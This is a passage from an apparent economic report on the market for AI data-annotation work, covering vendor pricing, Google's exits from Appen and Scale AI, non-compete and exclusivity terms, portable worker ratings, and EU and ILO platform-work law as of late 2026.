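In round numbers, these averages mean that a worker who would accept $7 an hour gets $9, and a buyer who would pay a little over $12 pays $10. The platform keeps the $1 difference. The 46 per cent is a share of the gain from the deal, so it can't be compared directly with the share of a customer's payment that reaches Appen's contributors.

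On this platform, each worker proposes an hourly rate. A worker who asks for more is less likely to get the job, so the best bid depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If c is the lowest rate the worker would accept and ε is the percentage fall in the chance of being hired when the bid rises by one per cent, the best bid is

w = c × ε/(ε − 1)

Stanton and Thomas found that workers' bids averaged 28 per cent above their costs, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.6. They measured buyers' response using changes in exchange rates, which alter what a dollar is worth to workers outside the United States, and changes in the number of applicants for similar jobs.

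A requester on Mechanical Turk has the opposite problem, because it sets the price and has to consider how many workers will refuse. Few workers do. The two formulas are symmetric, and in both cases the extra money goes to the side that sets the price.

Two features of the freelance platform kept workers from bidding one another down to the lowest rate they would accept. Buyers saw applicants as quite different from one another, and a standard improvement in a worker's characteristics affected demand as much as a 38 per cent change in pay. Buyers also considered only 18 applicants on average, usually those who had applied first. Buyers' limited search helps freelancers, whereas on Mechanical Turk workers struggled to compare offers, which helped requesters.

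The jobs were also much larger. Hired workers billed about 71 hours on average, so it was worth employers' time to read their profiles, which it wouldn't be for a two-minute task. Stanton and Thomas note that the platform they studied has no category for small tasks like those posted on Mechanical Turk.

Like the Mechanical Turk estimate, this one is an indirect measure of what the work was worth. It assumes that freelancers choose their bids to maximise their gain. The freelance records are old, but 113 workers surveyed in 2023 reported similar markups, of 23 to 38 per cent depending on the question. If each application takes five minutes, counting the failed ones cuts workers' total gain over the 30 months from $4.52 million to $2.05 million.

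Managed vendors advertise a rate that annotators can accept or decline, which is closer to how Mechanical Turk works. But a lawyer who writes rubrics is hard to replace, like the freelancers, so a vendor that needs one quickly may have to offer more. Someone who compares everyday chatbot answers lacks this leverage, especially if the vendor has a waiting list.

### Google leaves Appen

Appen's US workers helped train the Google model now called Gemini. After complaints and organising supported by the Alphabet Workers Union, they won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google announced it was ending Appen's contract. Silva reports that Google told the Guardian it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers.

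The timing suggests that the raise may have made Appen too expensive, but there is no direct evidence for this. In early 2025, Appen paid about half of its revenue to crowd workers. At that proportion, a 45 per cent raise would take roughly another 23 cents of each dollar from the customer, so Appen would have to charge more or give up about 60 per cent of its gross margin. The figures for the Google project could be quite different, and Google may have had other reasons to leave.

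The models of homing focus on how easily annotators can leave a vendor, but here the lab's ability to leave mattered too. Appen's raters could win a raise, but they could not make Google keep buying from Appen. Anyone who followed the work to a new vendor would have started at that vendor's rate, since the raise applied only to the job at Appen. A second account would have helped only if it was with a vendor that received Google's work or had other work available.

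Google had provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and its direct workforce by at least 100 people. The number of freelance contributors who lost work is unknown.

Appen's revenue fell by 39 per cent before Google left, from $447 million in 2021 to $273 million in 2023, according to Stock Analysis' *Appen Income Statement*. In 2024 it fell again, to $234 million. But Capital Brief's *Appen trims full year loss as AI projects boost revenue* reports that revenue without the Google contract grew by 16 per cent that year, to $220.9 million. These figures imply that Google's payments fell from about $83 million in 2023 to $13 million in 2024, while revenue from other customers rose by about $30 million.

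Most of the later growth came from China. The table combines the accounts already mentioned with Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026). The 2024 split is calculated from the growth rates.

| Revenue, millions of US dollars | Ended Google contract | Appen China | Rest of Appen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 59 | 162 | 234 |
| 2025 | 0 | 103 | 128 | 231 |
| First half of 2025 | 0 | 42 | 60 | 102 |
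| First half of 2026 | 0 | 76 | 44 | 120 |

Appen's business outside China shrank by 21 per cent in 2025, excluding the loss of Google, and by another 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. There were some signs of recovery by then: excluding its largest client, revenue from that business was 65 per cent higher in the second quarter than in the first, and Appen was winning work in coding, finance and robotics. The company also planned to save another $12 million a year by using AI in its own operations.

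Two years after losing its largest customer, Appen as a whole had almost recovered, but the people who had rated Google's answers may not have benefited. A Chinese company expanding abroad may need workers with different languages and skills. Appen's accounts report total payments to its crowd, but not hours or hourly rates, so they can't show whether contributors who stayed earned more or less.

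### Google leaves Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta announced it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. It paid $14.3 billion for shares without voting rights, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's work on AI.

Google quickly announced that it would stop using Scale AI, reportedly to prevent Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Silva cites reports that Google had been paying Scale AI $150 million, about 20 per cent of Scale AI's income, which would put that income at about $750 million. Other labs followed Google. A month later, Scale AI said it would cut 14 per cent of its workforce, affecting 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors.

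Google objected to the new owner, and nothing in the reports suggests that it was unhappy with the price or quality of the labels. The pricing models leave out this effect because they assume that labs care about a vendor's annotators and fees but not about who else is involved with the vendor. Annotation projects can reveal what a lab is trying to improve. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a Scale AI executive made much the same point about Chinese competitors, arguing that training data reveals the priorities of the labs that order it.

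Concerns like these reduce the number of vendors a lab will use. Besides Scale AI, at least nine vendors have received investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Google gained a board seat at Labelbox, which owns the annotation platform Alignerr, when it invested in 2019. Scale AI refuses to work for Chinese labs, while Appen serves both Chinese and American ones. A lab may therefore have only a few acceptable vendors, even though Silva cites a count of almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling.

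Google's departure left fewer possible projects for annotators who used only Scale AI's platforms, while those with accounts elsewhere had a chance of following the work. A second account is more useful when labs can leave suddenly, even if it doesn't raise the hourly rate in normal times.

Jobs were under pressure from more than the departures. Demand was also uncertain at Appen, a competing vendor, which could not predict when large language-model projects would resume, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) H1 2025 earnings summary*. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Scale AI's division that builds AI applications for companies was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months.

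Appen does not seem to have gained much from Scale AI's losses. Its revenue outside China rose from $60 million in the first half of 2025 to $68 million in the second, then fell to $44 million. Appen says its project work is usually concentrated in the second half of the year, so the rise may have been seasonal. Work that left Scale AI could have gone to labs' own staff or to private vendors such as Mercor, which 凤凰网 says reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025 and has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

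Meta also used its own employees to label data. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, describes an open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people after Meta drafted some of its best engineers for this work. This was an expensive way to get labels, but it shows that a lab unhappy with its vendors can do the labelling itself instead of switching to another vendor. If labs do more of the work themselves, vendors will have less power to charge high fees, and freelance annotators will have fewer buyers.

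In December 2026, Scale AI cut dozens of jobs from the team that does data work for the leading labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had about 1,300 full-time staff in mid-2026 and a revenue target of more than $1 billion for the year. That target is higher than the $750 million implied by figures from before Google left, but growth in applications for hospitals and law firms doesn't necessarily bring work for annotators.

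It is also unclear whether Google left completely. Faisal names both Google and OpenAI among the labs that the team serves, and says some clients "paused" their business. 新浪财经 names EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense as customers, but not Google. Google may have returned for some projects, or the description of the team may be out of date. A partial return would be typical of a lab that multi-homes, since it can stop and restart work with one vendor while continuing to use others.

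No public record shows whether the pay of Scale AI's annotators changed during these events. Scale AI told SOMO there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". But it lost a customer that provided a fifth of its income, so the claim about opportunities is hard to believe unless other customers quickly replaced the work. Hourly rates could well have stayed the same, because a vendor with less work can hand out fewer tasks instead of cutting rates.

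### Pay changes in 2025 and 2026

There are few documented changes in pay for the same work, and none isolates the effect of a competing vendor. In the clearest cut, Mercor paid Katya $8 an hour less on a later, almost identical project. If she had started on the advertised $45, this was an 18 per cent cut. Other vendors were hiring for AI training at the time, but Mercor evidently expected enough people to accept the lower rate.

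Whether Mercor was right depends on the elasticity. An 18 per cent pay cut reduces the work a buyer gets by 2 per cent at the elasticity of 0.1 measured on Mechanical Turk, and by 39 per cent at the 2.5 used in the pricing example. The number of people who refused the lower rate would help show which elasticity is closer, but Mercor has not published it.

An annotator may accept a lower offer because joining another vendor takes time. 凤凰网 describes Katya waiting several weeks between her interview with Mercor and her first offer. After her first project ended, Mercor offered her another that began with a training session 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. Suppose an annotator can work 15 hours a week, either starting immediately at $37 an hour or waiting three weeks for $45 elsewhere. Waiting costs $1,665 and the better job pays $120 more a week, so it takes almost 14 weeks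 in that job to make up the lost pay. An annotator who has already joined the second vendor can start at $45 immediately.

A second account can help a worker even if it doesn't raise the rate at either vendor, by sparing them from having to accept a poor offer just because it is the only one available that week. A comparison of hourly pay might miss this benefit of multi-homing.

Appen, by contrast, told SOMO that it had introduced new rates so that all contributors receive at least the equivalent of their local minimum wage. The announcement does not give an average increase or mention competing vendors. Appen may have been responding more to public criticism than to competition, since SOMO had asked it about its working conditions.

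High advertised rates for specialists don't show that pay has risen generally. PYMNTS reports that recruiters were offering $170 an hour for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers in October 2026, and experts made up 30 per cent of Prolific's participants. If those experts earned $60 an hour and everyone else, including the people doing ordinary comparisons, still earned $12, average pay would be $26.40, more than twice what most participants earned.

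AITraining.jobs recalculates its rate card every day, so copies saved over time could provide better evidence. When one vendor raises its rate for one kind of work, its competitors should have to follow within weeks if they share annotators whose hours are full. They would have less reason to respond if those annotators had spare time, or if the higher-paying vendor accepted very few people. Distinguishing these cases would require listings that show how many people each vendor hired and how many hours of work it gave them.

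## Contract terms and ratings that tie annotators to one platform

When a lab moves its work to another vendor, annotators can follow only if their contracts allow it and the new vendor accepts them. Several large vendors let annotators work for competitors. Annotators who leave can still end up worse off, partly because the new vendor can't see how well they worked for the old one.

### Bans on working for rivals

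Toloka, which also runs the Mindrift platform, lets its annotators work for anyone else, including its competitors (Toloka, 2026). It doesn't require a minimum amount of work or promise them any. HumanSignal also lets its contractors use other crowdsourcing services. Both companies treat annotators as independent contractors, and a ban on outside work would make that status harder to defend in court.

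Appen, which recruits annotators through CrowdGen, does not stop them from working for competitors either. But some of its customers require that people on a project have no connection with a competing project, because the work involves sensitive information. Appen says it states this on the project's page so annotators can decide whether to apply. Because the restriction protects the lab rather than the vendor, an annotator could work for both Appen and Toloka, but perhaps not for two rival labs through them. Annotators will find this rule hard to follow when vendors keep their clients' names secret.

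The broadest public restriction is in the worker terms on Mercor's website in September 2025, which Mercor may since have replaced. Workers agreed not to work "directly or indirectly" for any organisation that Mercor introduced them to, during the engagement or for two years afterwards, without Mercor's written consent. The clause seems designed to stop clients from hiring Mercor's workers directly. It does not ban work for other vendors, but labelling for the same client through another vendor could count as indirect work.

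Because labs share vendors, a literal reading could rule out much of an annotator's other work. Suppose vendor B gets equal amounts of work from five labs, and Mercor has already introduced Ana to three of them. She could then do only two-fifths of B's work, and she might not know which tasks came from the other two labs.

Mercor says in *Legal Support* that its current agreements include non-compete, non-solicitation and exclusivity clauses. It does not reproduce the clauses there, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive they are. Annotators can read the full agreements after signing an offer letter and can still decline them, but Mercor will not remove or change individual sections.

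Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, workers could not do the site's tasks through any other venue, and requesters could not ask them to. The rule protected Amazon's fee but did not stop anyone from joining another platform.

### Rules that make changing vendors harder

An annotator who is free to join a rival may still have to take unpaid tests first. *AI Training Jobs Platform*, an unsigned guide from aitrainer.work and so weak evidence, puts Alignerr's unpaid assessments at five to six hours. CrowdGen requires annotators to complete its qualifications without help, which is reasonable for a test of skill but means each new vendor takes more of the annotator's own time.

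Confidentiality rules make it hard for annotators to prove their experience. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also cover Remotasks and Scale AI's other platforms, forbid annotators to name customers or take project material off the platform, even to another platform that Scale AI owns. Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* allow annotators to list a Mercor contract on LinkedIn and describe the work in general terms. One of Mercor's sample descriptions mentions maintaining high accuracy in large annotation projects. Another vendor has no way to check such a statement, because the annotator can't name the client or show any of the work.

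Mercor doesn't write employment verification letters, but annotators can download an engagement letter with their contract dates, pay rate and expected hours. A high pay rate may suggest that Mercor valued an annotator's skills, but it doesn't show whether they read the responses before choosing between them.

Toloka, HumanSignal, CrowdGen, Outlier and Mercor all limit annotators to one account each. Annotators can still multi-home by having one account with every vendor, but the limit can make losing an account permanent. Once HumanSignal closes someone's account, they need permission to open another. Prolific does not let people open another account after it has closed theirs. Toloka permanently bans people who operate several accounts on its annotator platform.

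Vendors have good reasons for these rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in annotation accounts, in which some account owners in the United States and Europe hire people elsewhere to do the work and split the pay with them. A vendor can't tell which annotators are careful if several people share an account, or if someone it has dismissed comes back under another name.

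Monitoring software mainly affects annotators who try to work for two vendors in the same hour. According to Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*, its software records working time and takes periodic screenshots while the timer is running. Mercor can reduce or reverse pay for time logged during unrelated activities, so annotators have to stop the timer before switching to another vendor's tasks. Toloka may also track time, but it promises not to use the results to score productivity. Some of its tasks also record keystrokes and internet use. Neither company monitors annotators outside working sessions, so they can work for one vendor in the morning and another in the afternoon.

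### What a vendor would pay for exclusivity

A vendor that wants sole access to an expert could pay for exclusivity instead of banning work for other vendors. Armstrong and Wright studied such contracts in *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*. In their model, sellers see the platforms as interchangeable, while buyers prefer one or another. Sellers join several platforms, but the platforms compete by subsidising buyers and leave sellers none of the gains from trade. Annotators would be in the sellers' position if they cared little which vendor they worked for and labs strongly preferred particular vendors.

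This explains why exclusivity can be cheap. Someone who gains nothing from a second vendor needs almost no compensation for giving it up.

Suppose Ana, a tax lawyer, works 10 hours a week for each of two vendors at $80 an hour, which is what her time is worth in legal practice. Her work is worth $150 an hour to labs, but competition between the vendors keeps the price at $130, so each vendor makes $500 a week. A vendor with sole access to her could charge the full $150.

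If vendor A pays Ana a small retainer to leave B, A can charge its labs $200 a week more for its 10 hours. B loses its $500, and B's labs lose the $200 they were saving on the price. Apart from the retainer, Ana is no better or worse off, because she goes back to legal work. The market loses $700 a week, since 10 hours of work worth $150 an hour to labs no longer take place. A still profits if the retainer is below $200.

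B would pay up to $500 a week to keep sharing Ana, while A would pay at most $200 to exclude B. The contract should therefore fail if B hears about the offer in time and can match it.

A can afford a much better offer if it has enough work for all 20 of Ana's hours, perhaps because B's labs would follow her there. With sole access, A would make $1,400 a week at her current pay. If B can still use only 10 hours, it could offer her at most $700 a week for exclusivity, on top of the value of her time. A can beat that by paying just over $115 an hour.

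| Change per week if A pays $115 for all 20 hours | |
|---|---|
| Ana | +$700 |
| Vendor A | +$200 |
| Vendor B | −$500 |
| Labs | −$400 |

Nothing is wasted in this case, but Ana and A gain at the expense of labs and B. Ana's raise depends on B knowing how good she is. If B doesn't know, A can get the same contract for a little over $80 an hour. If B also has 20 hours of work, the two vendors could bid her pay up towards $150, and both would make less than the $500 they made when they shared her.

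Exclusivity is a worse deal for an expert when the vendor doesn't guarantee hours. An expert with no other job would earn $1,150 from 10 hours at $115 with one exclusive vendor, compared with $1,600 from 20 hours at $80 across two vendors. Few projects run long enough for a vendor to guarantee hours safely.

The contract also fails if labs can find another tax lawyer through B, because A then can't raise its price. General annotators are easy to replace, so a vendor gains little by paying them to work only for it. It may still want their full attention on work that is hard to check, or to recover the cost of training them.

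### Ratings that stay with the vendor

An annotator's quality record can tie her to a vendor without any exclusive contract. Mercor collects endorsements from colleagues and lets hiring managers make instant offers to people who have done well in its interviews and assessments. Neither helps her at another vendor. At CrowdGen, past performance doesn't normally affect whether someone qualifies for other projects, although it may bring an occasional invitation. Annotators there give up less of a record if they leave, but they also have less incentive to work carefully.

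Economists use the term "switching cost" for what an annotator loses by changing platforms. Suppose Ana earns $60 an hour at vendor A because of her record there, while vendor B pays newcomers $45 an hour for their first 120 hours and $60 after that. Moving would cost her $1,800. If she expects to work 600 hours, she would average $57 an hour at B, so A could cut her pay by almost $3 an hour and she would still earn more by staying.

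Multi-homing can reduce this cost. If A has no work for Ana on Fridays, she can build her record at B then, earning $45 an hour instead of nothing. But at five hours a week, she takes 24 weeks to reach the higher rate. An annotator who divides her time among many vendors may never build a strong record at any of them.

An experiment with 1,622 American Mechanical Turk workers tested how ratings affect the decision to switch platforms. The workers counted zeros in a series of rounds and could switch between two platforms after each one. A higher average rating brought a higher wage, and from the fourth round a platform could start charging a fee. When workers could take their ratings with them, they switched significantly more often, highly rated workers earned more, and platforms could profit less from workers' reluctance to leave. Money was the main reason for switching, but workers were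 also more likely to leave if they thought the fee was unfair.

The workers in the experiment counted zeros, a task with a right answer, so their ratings measured performance much better than a vendor can measure how carefully an annotator chose a preference label. The experiment also guaranteed that the new platform would take the ratings into account. In practice, the people who choose workers may not trust ratings from another platform.

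In another online experiment, with 239 participants, ratings from a different platform increased demand for a worker, but only about 35 per cent as much as ratings from the same platform. *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (Corten, Kas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 180 actual clients of five gig platforms. The results suggest that imported ratings increase trust only if they are for the same type of job and the worker has no ratings on the new platform yet. A good record of comparing chatbot answers might therefore help Ana get similar work at B, but not a project writing legal rubrics.

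If B's starting pay rose in proportion to the 35 per cent figure, Ana would begin at $50.25 instead of $45, and the transfer would cut her switching cost by about a third, from $1,800 to $1,170. The 239-person experiment also suggests that imported ratings could concentrate demand on workers who already have many ratings, leaving less work for newcomers.

These studies measured the reactions of clients who choose individual freelancers. A vendor that uses a test to admit thousands of annotators could make better use of an imported record. For example, it could skip the test for people who have passed hundreds of gold questions at another vendor, if it trusted the quality of those questions.

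### Sharing a record without spreading a mistake

Records that follow annotators between vendors could strengthen the penalty for careless work, which is weak when annotators can switch vendors. They could also spread one vendor's mistakes to others. Prolific's *Why participants get banned* acknowledges that Prolific's systems sometimes ban people wrongly. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes someone in India who compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier for about three days. Outlier suspended the worker's account for an unspecified policy breach, paid nothing, and never gave a proper explanation.

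Other suspensions are unrelated to the quality of the work. Since July 2026, Mercor has blocked sign-ins through services that hide a user's location, and it can pause the contracts of people who use them. One such service, Apple's iCloud Private Relay, is on by default for many subscribers. If vendors shared only a list of suspended people, an annotator who had left Private Relay on could look the same as one who had sold an account.

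The danger depends on what vendors share with one another. The table uses the earlier monitoring example, in which Ana divides her work equally among four vendors and each checks 50 of her labels a month. It shows the fraction of her work she can expect to lose if a vendor dismisses every annotator it flags.

| What the vendors share | Expected loss if fully careful | Expected loss if careful on 70 per cent of items |
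|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 48% |
| Bans, which all four vendors follow | 19% | 93% |
| The results of all 200 checks | 5% | 91% |
| The results of all 200 checks, with a higher bar for dismissal | 1% | 77% |

Sharing bans penalizes carelessness much more heavily, but it also nearly quadruples the loss to careful annotators. Sharing check results catches almost as many careless annotators without increasing the average loss to careful ones. In the last row, the vendors use some of the extra evidence to protect careful annotators and still catch far more careless ones than they would working separately.

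If vendors pooled their results, a mistake would be more serious for the annotator. A wrongly flagged annotator usually loses a quarter of her work when vendors don't share results, but she would lose all of it if all four relied on one joint decision. An appeal would then matter much more, especially if an outside reviewer could look at the disputed labels. Vendors would also have to agree on comparable checks, and pooling evidence could make it easier for them to hold down pay.

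Giving annotators control over their own records avoids a shared blacklist. Ana could show B her good results from A and use B's offer to ask A for a raise. But a careless annotator could leave a bad record behind and apply to B as a newcomer. B would have a reason to distrust anyone without a record, including real newcomers. A voluntary system would thus strengthen the penalty for carelessness only by making it harder for new annotators to get started.

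Portable records would also make stolen or rented accounts more valuable, because a buyer could use one good record to get work from several vendors. Identity checks would therefore have to transfer with the ratings.

### The law in December 2026

The most relevant law is Article 9 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive. It gives people a right to move the data that a platform's automated systems generate about their work, including ratings and reviews. The platform must send the data directly to a third party if the worker asks. The right applies to self-employed people as well as employees, and to work done in the EU for a platform based elsewhere. It could therefore let an annotator in Spain have an American vendor send her ratings to a competitor, although the competitor doesn't have to give them any weight.

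The Directive also addresses mistaken bans. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review. These rights would help most if vendors began to act on one another's records.

Whether annotators can use these rights yet depends on where they live. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done so. Before the deadline, CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps, and Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty about how states would implement the rules.

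The Directive also creates a presumption of employment, which a platform can challenge. For annotators who turn out to be employees, a separate 2019 EU directive generally prevents employers from banning second jobs outside working hours, with exceptions for reasons such as business confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab could cite those reasons to defend a rule like the one some of Appen's customers impose.

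Annotators in the EU already have a more limited right under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can ask a vendor for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which usually includes ratings, and Mercor accepts such requests. But the GDPR's right to move data covers what people have provided themselves, which probably excludes a score the vendor calculated. An annotator could still show another vendor a copy of her score, if confidentiality rules allow it, but that vendor would have to take her word that it was genuine.

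On 12 June 2026, the ILO adopted its first convention on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). The convention covers both employees and self-employed people (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, 2026), including those who do data work, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*. Its rules on algorithmic management could affect how vendors rate and suspend annotators. However, countries must first ratify the convention and put it into national law (Garcia, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, 2026). ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to bind any country before mid-2027.

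In the United States, limits on non-compete clauses vary by state. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide, but a court struck down its rule in 2024 and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes non-competes void, and *Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous guide for AI contractors from RBUS, cites it as a reason to question such terms. Mercor is based in San Francisco, so its two-year restriction might not survive a challenge in California. That would depend on which state's law applied and on whether the court decided that the clause limits where people can work or only protects Mercor's client relationships. An annotator who doesn't know the clause may be void could still turn down another vendor's work because of it.
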